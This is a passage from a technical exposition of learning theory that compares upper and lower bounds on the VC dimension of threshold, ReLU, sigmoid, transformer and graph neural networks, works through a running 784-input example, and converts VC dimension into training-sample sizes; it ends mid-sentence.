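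For the running example, a sigmoid takes three steps after the weighted sum (an exponential, an addition and a division), so $t = 157{,}302$ and $q = 100$. The version with $q$, which counts the exponentials separately, gives $7.7 \times 10^{13}$, only slightly worse than the bound from Theorem 8.13. The version with $t$ alone gives $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ because it treats every multiplication as a possible exponential. The theorem also covers units that the sigmoid result doesn't, such as the SiLU, which multiplies the sum by its own sigmoid, and radial basis units, which compute $e^{-r^2}$ from the distance $r$ between the input and a stored point.

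Even a loose polynomial bound on VC dimension shows that sigmoid networks of polynomial size cannot compute every yes/no function of $n$ bits. The class of all such functions has VC dimension $2^n$, so a network that can compute all of them, with weights chosen to suit each function, needs $WU$ to be at least roughly $2^{n/2}$, which is about $10^{15}$ for 100 bits. According to Karpinski and Macintyre, no earlier method could show that polynomial size is insufficient, even for sigmoid networks of constant depth.

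### The gap that remains

The best lower bound for sigmoid networks is of order $W^2$, from a construction by Koiran and Sontag. Their networks have a number of units proportional to $W$, and the upper bound for such networks is of order $W^4$.

Karpinski and Macintyre expected to close most of this gap. In a short 1995 summary, *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks*, they wrote that they were working on a way to remove all the exponentials at once, which would replace $(WU)^2$ with $WU$. In their 1997 paper, they suspected that Khovanskii's $2^{q(q-1)/2}$ could be lowered to the order of $q^q$. Either improvement would reduce the figure for the running example from 63 trillion to a few billion; the lower-order term in Theorem 8.13 alone is 2.9 billion.

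Neither has happened. Huang and Li still listed $O(W^2U^2)$ as the general bound in November 2025. In July 2026, *Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (Lezeau and Lotz, 2026) still had the factor $2^{h(h-1)/2}$ in its general estimate for a network with $h$ sigmoid units. Lezeau and Lotz avoid this factor for one hidden layer whose weights are fractions, using the same kind of substitution that worked for whole-number pixels but applying it to the inputs instead of the weights. Their estimate then grows as $h^n$ for $n$ inputs. However, it concerns the decision boundary of a single network in the space of inputs, so it doesn't improve the VC bound, which requires counting in the space of parameters.

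The upper bound is probably loose. Khovanskii's estimate can be far too large, as the comparison of 11 solutions with $2^{55}$ shows, and no known sigmoid network has a VC dimension near $W^4$. But this is a guess about the proof technique, and the modified sigmoid with infinite VC dimension shows that a curve's shape is not a reliable guide to its VC dimension.

### Attention

A *transformer*, the architecture behind current language models, takes as input a sequence of $T$ vectors, where $T$ is the *context length*. Each vector represents one *token*, a word or piece of a word, usually with a *position encoding* added to mark the token's place in the sequence. Each layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, followed by a small ReLU network that processes each position separately with the same weights. The output comes from the vector at the last position.

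An *attention head* has three weight matrices. Multiplying the vector at position $j$ by these matrices gives a *query* $q_j$, a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$. The score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The *softmax* function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

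$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output at } i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j.$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. In many transformers, including those that generate text, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The matrices are the same at every position, so $W$ doesn't depend on the sequence length $T$. But $V$ might, because the numbers of operations and exponentials both grow with $T$. Each head computes one exponential for every pair of positions. Softmax also contains the sigmoid, since with two scores, $a$ and 0, the first weight is $e^a/(e^a+1) = \sigma(a)$. All the difficulties of sigmoid networks therefore carry over.

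### Hard attention: a nearly exact answer

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, avoid the exponential by studying *hard attention*, where all the weight goes to the position with the highest score, and tied positions share it equally. Softmax approaches this when the scores are multiplied by a large number. For a hard-attention transformer with $W$ parameters, $L$ layers and context length $T$, they prove that

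$$V = O(WL\log(TW)),$$

and that some transformers of this size reach order $WL\log(TW/L)$.

The upper bound extends the layer-by-layer splitting of the parameter space used for ReLU networks. For $N$ fixed input sequences, every query, key and value is a polynomial in the parameters within any region where the choices made in earlier layers are constant. The difference between two scores for the same query is then also a polynomial, and its sign (positive, negative or zero) determines which position scores higher or whether they tie. Once the region is split so that all these signs are constant, each head outputs the average of a fixed set of polynomials, and the argument for ReLU units applies as before.

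The proof needs on the order of $T^3$ comparisons per head and sequence, because each of the $T$ queries has about $T^2/2$ pairs of positions. This count appears only inside Warren's logarithm, where it adds $3\log T$ per parameter and layer. For a network with a billion parameters, increasing the sequence length from a thousand tokens to a million increases $\log(TW)$ by only a quarter.

The lower bound shows that a transformer can use the length of its context to store labels. Suppose $T = 1{,}025$ and there are ten input sequences. In the $i$th sequence, position $t$ carries the $i$th binary digit of $t$, for $t$ from 0 to 1,023, and the last position holds the query. Let one parameter hold an integer $s$ from 0 to 1,023, and choose the queries and keys so that position $t$ has score $2st - t^2$, which is highest at $t = s$. Attention then retrieves the digit at position $s$, so the output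 for the $i$th sequence is the $i$th digit of $s$. Since $s$ can have any ten binary digits, this one parameter can fit any labeling of the $\log_2(T-1) = 10$ sequences.

To get the factor $L$, Yang and colleagues pack $L$ such numbers into one parameter, as digits in base $2T$. Each layer uses attention to read the leading digit, subtracts it and multiplies the remainder by $2T$, which brings the next digit to the front. A gate keeps the digit from the layer that the input specifies. With order $W$ such parameters, the transformer shatters a set whose size is of order $WL\log T$. The remaining part of the bound, $WL\log(W/L)$, comes from ordinary ReLU networks, which transformers contain.

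### Learning from written-out reasoning

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Yang and colleagues ask how many examples a transformer needs if each training example shows all $T'$ tokens of the reasoning, but only the final token is scored at test time. They assume that some transformer in the class produces every step correctly, and they ignore how much computation it takes to find that transformer.

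The obvious method, *teacher forcing*, selects a transformer that predicts each token of the reasoning correctly when given the correct tokens before it. To reach a test error of $\epsilon$, this takes of the order of

$$\frac{WL\log((T+T')W)}{\epsilon}$$

examples, up to a factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ and a term for the confidence level. The proof applies the splitting argument to all the steps together and counts the ways in which generated reasoning can match or differ from a reference. A thousand extra tokens of reasoning therefore cost little, because they only lengthen the context inside the logarithm.

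In the worst case, a cleverer method can't learn more from the intermediate steps, because every method needs at least on the order of $WL\log((T+T')W/L)/\epsilon$ examples. The hard case is a transformer that writes out a table of all binary strings before it answers. The table is the same whatever the correct answers are, so it gives the learner no information about them, but the transformer can use it in its last step as it used the context above. Real reasoning steps are presumably more informative than this table. The paper leaves open how much the steps help compared with seeing only the answers.

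### Softmax attention

The method of Yang and colleagues does not work for softmax, so they could only cite Theorem 8.14, which gives a bound polynomial in $T$. Real transformers also contain *layer normalisation*, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread. This involves a square root, which Theorem 8.14 does not cover.

Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, handle both by going back to Karpinski and Macintyre's general theorem. For any fixed softmax transformer architecture, they prove that the VC dimension on inputs of length $n$ is $O(n^4)$. The proof has to deal with three obstacles:

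- The ReLU units are not smooth at zero, so the proof writes the transformer as a formula with a separate smooth function for each pattern of active units. The number of functions is exponential in $n$, but only its logarithm counts.
- Divisions and square roots become extra unknowns with polynomial equations, in the same way as the sigmoid outputs did.
- Every attention score becomes an unknown too, which makes all the exponents linear.

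There is one exponential for each pair of positions in each head and each equation, so the number of exponentials is proportional to $n^2$. Khovanskii's quadratic term squares this number, which gives $n^4$.

Suppose a small transformer has 10,000 parameters, two layers and four heads in total, and reads 100 tokens. If every position attends to all 100, each run computes 40,000 exponentials. Without layer normalisation, Theorem 8.14 applies, and its leading term is $(10{,}000 \times 40{,}001)^2 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{17}$. With hard attention, $WL\log_2(TW)$ is about 400,000, before the constant factor.

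The lower bound of Dooley and colleagues is linear in $n$. They show that one transformer can compute any yes/no function that depends only on how many 1s a string of bits contains, so it can assign any labels to strings that each contain a different number of 1s. But the construction keeps the weights fixed and changes only the position encoding, which has one adjustable number for each position. The number of adjustable values grows with $n$, so the result doesn't show that a fixed number of them can shatter a linear number of inputs. If the position encoding is fixed, the lookup construction for hard attention should still work with softmax when the scores are large enough, giving a lower bound of order $\log n$.

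| | Yang and colleagues | Dooley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | All on the highest score | Softmax |
| Layer normalisation | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Position encoding | Fixed | Fixed or adjustable |
| Quantities in the bound | Parameters, layers and length | Length only, for a fixed architecture |
| Upper bound | $O(WL\log(TW))$ | $O(n^4)$ |
| Lower bound | Order $WL\log(TW/L)$ | Order $n$, by changing the position encoding |

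The two upper bounds don't contradict each other, and it's an open question whether replacing hard attention with softmax raises the VC dimension that much. The bounds depend differently on length entirely because of the exponential. Layer normalisation adds unknowns but no exponentials.

Some yes/no functions of strings depend only on how often each symbol occurs. For strings of length $n$ over a six-symbol alphabet, there are on the order of $n^5$ possible lists of counts, so the class of all such functions has VC dimension of order $n^5$. For long strings this exceeds even the loose $n^4$ bound, so no softmax transformer of fixed size can compute all of these functions, even with weights of infinite precision. By a related argument, Dooley and colleagues show that a fixed transformer can't read the binary digits of an input number beyond a position of order $n^4$.

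### Architectures that grow with their input

Recurrent networks and graph networks also apply the same weights many times, and for fixed $W$ their bounds grow with input size. A *graph network* gives each node of a graph a vector and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of neighbouring nodes, using the same weights at every node. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli, 2024) proves a bound of order $W^4N^2$ for graphs with $N$ nodes and sigmoid, tanh or arctangent units. Koiran and Sontag's bound for recurrent sigmoid networks has the same form, with sequence length in place of $N$. Both follow from counting each unit once for every node or time step, which turns $(WU)^2$ into $(WUN)^2$. Nodes whose surroundings look alike get the same vector, so D'Inverno and colleagues can replace $N$ by the number of distinguishable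 kinds of node, which may be far smaller.

For piecewise polynomial units, the best bound for graph networks in their comparison grows only as $\log N$. It still has no limit as the graphs get larger, and *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (Daniëls and Geerts, 2024) shows that this is unavoidable. The paper uses a network with one layer, one number per node and one adjustable whole number $\gamma$ with $b$ binary digits. For every number $m$ below $2^b$ whose $j$th digit is 1, the $j$th graph contains one node with $m+2$ neighbours. The activation function is a narrow spike that is nonzero only for a node whose number of neighbours matches $\gamma$, so the network outputs 1 on the $j$th graph exactly when the $j$th digit of $\gamma$ is 1. The network therefore shatters all $b$ graphs, and its VC dimension is infinite if the graphs may be arbitrarily large. The graphs need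 on the order of $4^b$ nodes, so $b$ grows as $\log N$, in agreement with the upper bound.

*Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) uses Theorem 8.14 to prove that some architectures cannot do a simple task. The network reads $n$ bits, then a number $i$, and must output the $i$th bit. After reading the bits, a small recurrent layer keeps only a state of $p$ numbers. We can treat these numbers as the parameters of a program whose input is $i$. If the network is always right, changing the bits produces every possible labelling of the inputs $1, \ldots, n$, so the program shatters them. By Theorem 8.14, the program's VC dimension is at most of the order of $p^2t^2$, where $t$ is the number of steps it takes to compute the answer, so $pt$ must be at least of the order of $\sqrt{n}$.

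The argument extends to any constant number of layers, and to state-space models such as Mamba and transformers with masked linear attention, two newer designs that also compress the past into a short summary. A softmax transformer can do the task with one small layer because it keeps all the tokens and can attend to the right one. In experiments with 64 bits, recurrent networks, Mamba and masked linear attention with up to four layers consistently failed to learn the task.

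## How far the bounds are from the true VC dimension

For the network with 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units and one threshold output, the upper bounds so far range from 1.68 million to 49 billion. With sigmoid units in place of the ReLUs, the general bound is 63 trillion.

A bound like $WL\log W$ uses only a few counts, so it is the same for every network that shares them. If some network with those counts has a VC dimension close to the bound, nobody can prove a bound of smaller order from the same counts. The bound may still be far from the VC dimension of a particular network.

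In a threshold network with a single real input, each first-layer unit switches at most once along the line, so 100 units cut the line into at most 101 intervals. The later layers receive only the first-layer outputs, which are constant on each interval, so the label can change at most 100 times and the network cannot shatter any set of 102 points. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* that the same limit on label changes holds along every straight line in the input space, whatever the depth. A network with one input and ten hidden layers of 100 threshold units has 91,201 parameters. Baum and Haussler's bound on its VC dimension is 2.1 million, while the true value is 101. For threshold networks in general, though, their bound is tight up to a constant factor.

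Showing that a bound has the best possible order requires building networks with a large VC dimension. Nearly all the constructions for deep networks use *bit extraction*, which stores many labels in the digits of one weight and uses the input to select which digit to read.

### Storing labels in the digits of a weight

Suppose a classifier has three parameters, each with four binary digits after the point. An input is a pair $(i, j)$, and the classifier outputs the $j$th digit of the $i$th parameter. Each of the 12 inputs corresponds to a different digit, and the digits can be set independently, so the class shatters all 12 inputs.

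A program can read the digits by doubling. Say the first parameter is 0.1011 in binary and the input is $(1, 3)$. Doubling gives 1.011, which is at least 1, so the first digit is 1. Subtracting 1 and doubling again gives 0.11, which is less than 1, so the second digit is 0. The next doubling gives 1.1, so the third digit, which is the label, is 1.

With $W$ parameters of $M$ digits each, the same program shatters $WM$ inputs. It needs about five steps per digit: one to double, one to compare with 1, one to subtract, and two to keep track of the position. It also needs about $\log_2 W$ comparisons to find the right parameter. If $M$ is much larger than $\log_2 W$, the running time $t$ is about $5M$, so the VC dimension is at least about $Wt/5$. The upper bound from the operation-count theorem, $4W(t+2)$, is about twenty times as large, so its order $Wt$ is the best possible.

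Goldberg and Jerrum proved this with a slightly different program. Its input is a single number $2^{-i}$, whose only non-zero binary digit marks a position in the list of all the parameters' digits.

### Networks with quadratic VC dimension

A network can carry out the same procedure if it has both threshold units and linear units, which output their weighted sum unchanged. A threshold unit finds the first digit of the stored number by testing whether the number is at least ½. A linear unit then doubles the number and subtracts that digit, and the next pair of units repeats these steps for the next digit.

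Koiran and Sontag, in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, build a network of this kind that stores $n$ numbers of $n$ digits each. Given an input $(x, y)$, some threshold units select the $y$th number, a chain of units extracts its digits, and a final group picks out the $x$th. The network has $19n - 13$ weights and shatters $n^2$ inputs. With $n = 100$, it has 1,887 weights and shatters 10,000 inputs. With $n = 1{,}000$, it has 18,987 weights and shatters a million.

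The VC dimension of these networks is therefore at least about $W^2/361$, so the $O(W^2)$ bound has the best possible order if the depth is unlimited. This result doesn't determine the constant factors. For the same network, the bound of order $WU$ is about 420 times the number of inputs that the network is known to shatter.

The construction also works with a single kind of activation function. Koiran and Sontag require only that the function approaches different limits at $-\infty$ and $+\infty$ and has a non-zero slope somewhere. A unit with very large incoming weights then behaves like a threshold unit, while one with very small incoming weights uses only a tiny, almost straight piece of its curve, so it behaves like a linear unit once the next layer scales its output back up. Standard sigmoid networks can therefore have a VC dimension of order $W^2$.

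The linear units are essential because a threshold unit outputs a single bit and so cannot pass the unread digits to the next layer. Kong and colleagues showed that a network with $L$ hidden layers of $p$ threshold units and a fixed number $d$ of inputs has VC dimension at most of order $p^d$, however deep it is. With one linear unit in each layer, the VC dimension is of order $Lp^2 + L^2p$, up to logarithmic factors. Connections that skip layers also remove the $p^d$ limit.

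### Threshold units alone

Threshold networks cannot use bit extraction, and for years researchers conjectured that their VC dimension was at most a constant times $W$. Maass disproved this in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (1994) by finding another way to store several labels in one weight.

Maass's weights are whole numbers from 1 to $n$, so each holds $\log_2 n$ bits. Part of the input encodes a number $p$, and the network uses two threshold units per weight $w$. One tests whether $p \ge w$ and the other whether $p \le w$, so both output 1 only if $p = w$. Exactly one of $n$ different weights matches $p$, and its position, written in binary, supplies $\log_2 n$ labels. Different values of $p$ must have different positions, but their required labels may be the same, so he writes each block of labels as the bitwise sum of two blocks, neither of which repeats across values of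 $p$.

The complete network has at most $17n^2$ connections and shatters $n^2\log_2 n$ inputs. That number has the same order as the upper bound $W\log W$, but the constant is small. The network shatters more inputs than it has weights only when $n \ge 2^{17}$, and at $n = 2^{17}$ it has about 275 billion weights.

### ReLU networks

Extracting a digit is harder with ReLU units, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and a number's binary digits change in jumps. The first digit, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 as the number rises past ½. The network has to replace the jump with a steep ramp that fits in the gap between neighbouring stored numbers, which requires weights of about $2^m$ for numbers with $m$ digits.

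*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* writes the labels as digits of a base-3 number instead of a binary one, using only the digits 0 and 1.

A number whose first digit is 0 is then at most 1/6, while one whose first digit is 1 is at least 1/3. Two ReLU units can compute the first digit of a number $b$ exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(6b-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(6b-2)$, and subtracting that digit from $3b$ leaves the number formed by the remaining digits. According to *Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (2024), this encoding was new in bit extraction but has roots in older work on the computational power of neural networks.

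Reading one digit takes a fixed number of layers, so a network with $L$ layers can read a number of digits proportional to $L$. If most of the $W$ parameters store labels, the VC dimension is of order $WL$. Bartlett and colleagues gained a logarithmic factor by reading $r$ digits at a time. They split the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^r$ equal parts and use five ReLU units per part to detect whether the number lies in it. The part containing the number determines its first $r$ digits. A block that reads $r$ digits has five layers for any $r$, but its parameter count grows roughly as $2^r$.

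A network with a million parameters and 53 layers can have ten blocks. With one digit per block, each stored weight holds 10 labels, so the network shatters 10.0 million inputs. With nine digits per block, the blocks use about 103,000 parameters, but each of the remaining 897,000 holds 90 labels, so the network shatters 80.7 million inputs. The layered upper bound for this network is about 1.4 billion, about 17 times the 80.7 million.

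The best choice of $r$ gives a VC dimension of order $WL\log(W/L)$, and bit extraction cannot do better. To read the last of $m$ binary digits, a network must tell odd whole numbers from even ones up to $2^m - 1$, so its output must switch between high and low about $2^m$ times. The output of a ReLU network with one input is piecewise linear, and each layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most a factor that is, on average, proportional to $W/L$. Bartlett and colleagues use this to prove that $m$ is at most of order $L\log(W/L)$. At most $W$ weights can store labels, with at most $m$ labels each, so the total is at most of order $WL\log(W/L)$, which their construction reaches.

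Their theorem doesn't support their further claim that, for activation functions with pieces of degree $\ell \ge 2$, closing the gap between $WL\log(W/L)$ and the upper bound $WL^2 + WL\log W$ will take a different technique. For these functions, the theorem allows $m$ to be as large as about $\tfrac{1}{2}L^2\log_2 \ell$, which leaves room for bit extraction to reach the order $WL^2$.

### The gaps that are still open

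For ReLU networks, the lower bound $WL\log(W/L)$ and the upper bound $WL\log W$ have the same order unless the depth is nearly as large as the number of parameters, and even then they differ by at most a logarithmic factor. In the extreme case where every layer has the same small number of units, *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves matching upper and lower bounds of order $L^2$.

The gaps are larger for piecewise-polynomial activations of higher degree, where the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of up to $L$, and for sigmoids, where the lower bound grows as $W^2$ and the upper bound as $W^4$. Two papers from the second half of 2026, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* and *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, still rely on the old upper bounds. In the second paper, the upper and lower bounds on the learning error differ by a factor of $L$.

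The gap for sigmoids also affects how many units we can prove a network needs to read $n$ bits and a position and return the bit at that position. The argument for recurrent networks applies to feed-forward networks too. For fixed weights, the $n$ bits only shift the sum that each of the $U$ units receives, so they act as $U$ adjustable biases. A network with these biases as its parameters must have VC dimension at least $n$. The bound $(WU)^2$ with $W = U$ limits this VC dimension to the order of $U^4$, so $U$ must be at least of order $n^{1/4}$.

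*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) still gives $n^{1/4}$ as the best general lower bound for this task, although it proves a lower bound of order $n/\log n$ for a single hidden layer. Sigmoid networks with about $\sqrt{n}$ units can do the task. An upper bound of order $W^2$ on the VC dimension would show that this size is optimal, as the $WU$ bound already does for ReLU networks.

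### A lower bound for the running example

Baum and Haussler give a lower bound for networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. With $n$ inputs and $k$ hidden units, the VC dimension is at least $2\lfloor k/2 \rfloor n$, which is 78,400 for 784 inputs and 100 units. The network can shatter any 78,400 points in general position. In any labelling, one label belongs to at most half of the points, or 39,200. These split into 50 groups of 784 or fewer, and for each group some hyperplane contains its points and no others. Two threshold units can pick out a thin slice around each hyperplane, so 100 units are enough.

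This proof works only for threshold units, or sigmoids with weights large enough to imitate them. Imitating a threshold unit takes two ReLUs, so for 100 ReLUs the same argument gives only 39,200. But a different set of inputs, all black-and-white images, gives 78,400 for ReLUs too.

A network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units can shatter 78,400 black-and-white images of 784 pixels. The construction starts from 100 original images, each with its own three white pixels on a black background. The 78,400 images are those that differ from one of the originals in exactly one pixel. Each original has its own hidden unit, which starts from 1 and subtracts a fixed penalty of ½ or 1½ for each pixel in which the input differs from that original. (This is a weighted sum plus a bias, because every pixel is 0 or 1.) If the input differs only in pixel $j$, the unit is active when the penalty for that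 pixel is ½ and inactive when it is 1½. The input differs from each of the other 99 originals in at least five pixels, so their units are inactive. The output unit adds the 100 outputs and gives the label 1 if the total is positive. Each penalty therefore sets the label of one image, so the network can produce any labeling of the 78,400 images.

The true VC dimension is larger than this. The sum of the ReLU outputs is positive exactly where at least one unit is active, so the network can produce any union of 100 half-spaces. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) proves that in $n \ge 4$ dimensions, unions of $k$ half-spaces have a VC dimension of order $nk\log k$. This settled a question open since a 1989 paper by Blumer and colleagues. Several papers had wrongly assumed that there was no $\log k$ factor.

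In 784 dimensions, their construction shatters 62,720 points with 64 half-spaces and 28,224 points with 32. Each of the four remaining half-spaces can shatter 784 points. If we place these six sets near different corners of a very large cube, no half-space used for one set reaches any of the others, and the network shatters all the points together:

$$V \ge 62{,}720 + 28{,}224 + 4 \times 784 = 94{,}080.$$

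So the network can shatter a set with about 1.2 inputs per parameter. These inputs are nothing like images, because each possible value of a coordinate is more than 784 times the previous one.

### The bounds side by side

| Hidden units | Bound | Value | Per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Operation count | at most 49 billion | 628,000 |
| ReLU | Units times parameters ($WU$) | at most 27 million | 344 |
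| ReLU | Comparisons only | at most 16.8 million | 213 |
| ReLU | Written-out formula | at most 16.4 million | 209 |
| ReLU | Layered bound, 1998 | at most 8.9 million | 113 |
| ReLU | Layered bound, 2017 | at most 2.09 million | 27 |
| ReLU | Layered count, solved numerically | at most 1.68 million | 21 |
| Threshold | Baum and Haussler's bound | at most 1.27 million | 16 |
| Threshold | Layered bound, 2017 | at most 1.04 million | 13 |
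| Sigmoid | General bound, $(WU)^2$ | at most 63 trillion | 800 million |
| Sigmoid, whole-number pixels | Substitution | at most 4.4 million | 56 |
| Any, 32-bit weights | Storage | at most 2.52 million | 32 |
| Any, 16-bit weights | Storage | at most 1.26 million | 16 |
| ReLU, threshold or sigmoid | Unions of half-spaces | at least 94,080 | 1.2 |

For ReLU units with exact real weights, the VC dimension is between 94,080 and 1.68 million. The best upper bound is therefore at most 18 times too high, while the operation-count bound is at least 29,000 times too high.

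### Counting bits of storage

The two storage rows come from the limit $V \le Wb$ for $W$ parameters of $b$ bits each. With 16-bit weights, the limit for the running example is 1.26 million, which is lower than every bound for ReLU units.

Goldberg and Jerrum fairly object that this count ignores what the classifier computes. The count is the same for a sine unit as for a threshold unit, although only the sine unit has infinite VC dimension. Storing the same network in a format with twice as many bits also doubles the count. Goldberg and Jerrum wanted to know which kinds of classifier can be learned from a reasonable number of examples, and the storage count doesn't show that.

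But someone with a particular network needs only a valid bound, the smaller the better. In the running example, the storage bound is smaller than the layered bound for weights of up to 21 bits. Its advantage is much larger in deeper networks. The network with nine hidden layers of 100 ReLU units has a layered bound of 23.9 million, or 150 per parameter, so the storage bound is smaller even with 64-bit weights. For sigmoid networks, the storage bound is smaller at any precision in use.

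The storage count also remains valid when the computer rounds the result of each operation, as real computers do, because it only requires that the same weights always give the same classifier. The operation-count theorem doesn't allow rounding as a single step, so it describes an idealised network that computes exactly. In the storage count, $b$ is the number of bits per weight in the finished network. If someone trains with 32-bit weights and then rounds them to 8 bits, $b$ is 8, but the training error has to be that of the rounded network.

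At low precision, the bit count can be close to the true VC dimension. *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* studies a single threshold unit with $N$ weights that are all 1 or −1. Its VC dimension is more than $(N+3)/2$ and at most $N$, because the weights take $N$ bits to store. The image construction for the running example uses only four values for the hidden weights (½, 1½ and their negatives), so two bits are enough for each. If the other 201 parameters have 16 bits each, the VC dimension is between 78,400 and 160,016.

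Finite precision also limits bit extraction. The network with a million parameters and 53 layers needs 90 bits for each stored weight, more than any common weight format has. With 16-bit weights, its VC dimension is at most 16 million, and adding layers without adding parameters doesn't raise that limit.

### Which bound to use

If the weights have a known precision, the tighter upper bound on the VC dimension is the smaller of $Wb$ and the bound for the activation function.

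- **Threshold units:** the layered bound is below the 16-bit storage count for networks with up to about 520 units, and below the 32-bit count up to about 15 million units. If the network has only a few inputs, the limit from the width of the first layer may be much smaller than both.
- **ReLU units:** with 32-bit weights, the layered bound is the smaller one for a single hidden layer of up to about 520 units. In deeper networks storage usually gives less. For exact weights, use the layered bound, or the $WU$ bound if the layers have only about five units each.
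- **Pieces of degree 2 or more:** compute both the layered bound and the $WU$ bound, because either can be smaller, and compare them with storage.
- **Sigmoid or softmax units:** use storage. If the weights have to be exact, the substitution works for one hidden layer of sigmoids with whole-number inputs. Other sigmoid networks need the $(WU)^2$ bound.
- **Shared weights:** storage counts each weight once, however often the network uses it. The small convolutional network with 27 parameters gets a bound of 432 with 16-bit weights, compared with 860 from the layered bound.

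The bounds for exact weights are more useful than $Wb$ for studying how the VC dimension grows with depth or width, because $Wb$ depends only on the number of parameters and their precision.

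## From VC dimension to sample size, and the case for fewer parameters

The network with 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units and one thresholded output has a VC dimension between 94,080 and 1.68 million. To see what this range implies about overfitting, we have to convert it into a number of training examples. That number also depends on the test error $\epsilon$ we are prepared to accept and the chance $\delta$ that the training sample is so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails. The calculations below use $\epsilon = 10\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$.

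### When some classifier fits every example

Finite classes show where the formulas come from. A classifier whose test error exceeds $\epsilon$ labels a random example correctly with probability less than $1-\epsilon$, so it fits $m$ independent examples with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}$. If the class contains $|C|$ classifiers, the chance that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is at most $|C|e^{-\epsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ as soon as

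$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{|C|}{\delta}.$$

With that many examples, any classifier in the class that fits them all has a test error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Raising the confidence takes few extra examples because $\delta$ is inside the logarithm. At 10% error, lowering $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million takes only 92 more examples.

For infinite classes, Blumer and colleagues proved that the same conclusion holds if the VC dimension is $V$ and

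$$m \ge \max\left(\frac{4}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{2}{\delta},\; \frac{8V}{\epsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Goldberg and Jerrum give this theorem as their reason for bounding $V$. Its proof is the second-sample argument from the section on Sauer's lemma. For classifiers that fit the training sample, the argument bounds the chance of failure by $2\,\Pi(2m)\,2^{-\epsilon m/2}$, where $\Pi$ is the growth function. Applying Sauer's lemma to this bound gives the formula.

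The constants are loose. For a single threshold unit with 784 inputs, which has a VC dimension of exactly 785, the formula gives a sample size of 441,000 at 10% error.

### When no classifier fits

Real labels contain mistakes, and the class may not contain the right rule. The usual goal is then a test error within $\epsilon$ of the lowest error any classifier in the class achieves, and the number of examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

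The reason is that a single mistake no longer rules a classifier out. If the best classifier has a 20% error rate and another has 21%, both make plenty of mistakes on the sample, and we have to tell two frequencies apart. The random error in a frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many examples. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality puts every classifier's training error within $\epsilon$ of its test error once $m \ge \ln(2|C|/\delta)/(2\epsilon^2)$. For a class of VC dimension $V$, the number of examples is of the order of

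$$\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

and Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, note that simply choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors achieves this.

They study a case in between, where every input has one correct label but no classifier in the class gets all of them right. Clean labels bring back the $1/\epsilon$ rate if any two classifiers in the class disagree on at most $K$ inputs. The required sample size is then at most of order $K^{1/3}V^{2/3}/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors and terms in $\delta$. This doesn't help for a network that reads images, because changing only the output unit can make it answer yes to every image or no to every image, so $K$ is the number of possible images. With 784 pixels of 256 grey levels, $K^{1/3}$ has 630 digits.

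### How many examples are necessary

Both formulas give numbers that are enough. To show that a certain number is necessary, we can put numbers on the earlier case of a shattered set labelled by coin tosses. If the set has $V$ inputs and all are equally likely, a learner that has seen $m$ examples knows at most $m$ of the labels and has to guess the rest, so its error is at least $(V-m)/(2V)$ on average. From this, Blumer and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee error $\epsilon$ with fewer than

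$$V\bigl(1 - 2(\epsilon(1-\delta)+\delta)\bigr)$$

examples. For the running example, $V \ge 94{,}080$ makes this about 73,600. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. For a network of this size, then, no theorem that holds for all distributions can guarantee 10% error from a dataset as large as MNIST, however clever its proof. In the bad case, 60,000 random draws would miss about 53% of the 94,080 points, and the learner would get half of those wrong, for an error of about 26%.

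This lower bound barely depends on $\epsilon$. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) cites a later one, $(V-1)/(32\epsilon)$, which is the larger of the two for errors below about 3%. The upper bound has the same form but with an extra factor of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. That factor remained a puzzle for over twenty years, until Hanneke removed it by training many classifiers on heavily overlapping parts of the data and taking a majority vote. The vote need not belong to the class, which matters because Ben-David and colleagues report that the logarithm is unavoidable in general for methods whose output must belong to it. Later work found simpler voting schemes, including one with three classifiers.

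So when a classifier fits, $V/\epsilon$ is the correct order for the worst distribution, but this doesn't settle the constants. At 10% error the logarithm is only about 7, while the constants in the upper and lower bounds (8 and 1/32) differ by a factor of 256.

### Baum and Haussler's rule of thumb

Baum and Haussler applied the theory to networks of threshold units. If a network has $W$ parameters and $U$ units, and training reaches an error of at most $\epsilon/2$ on

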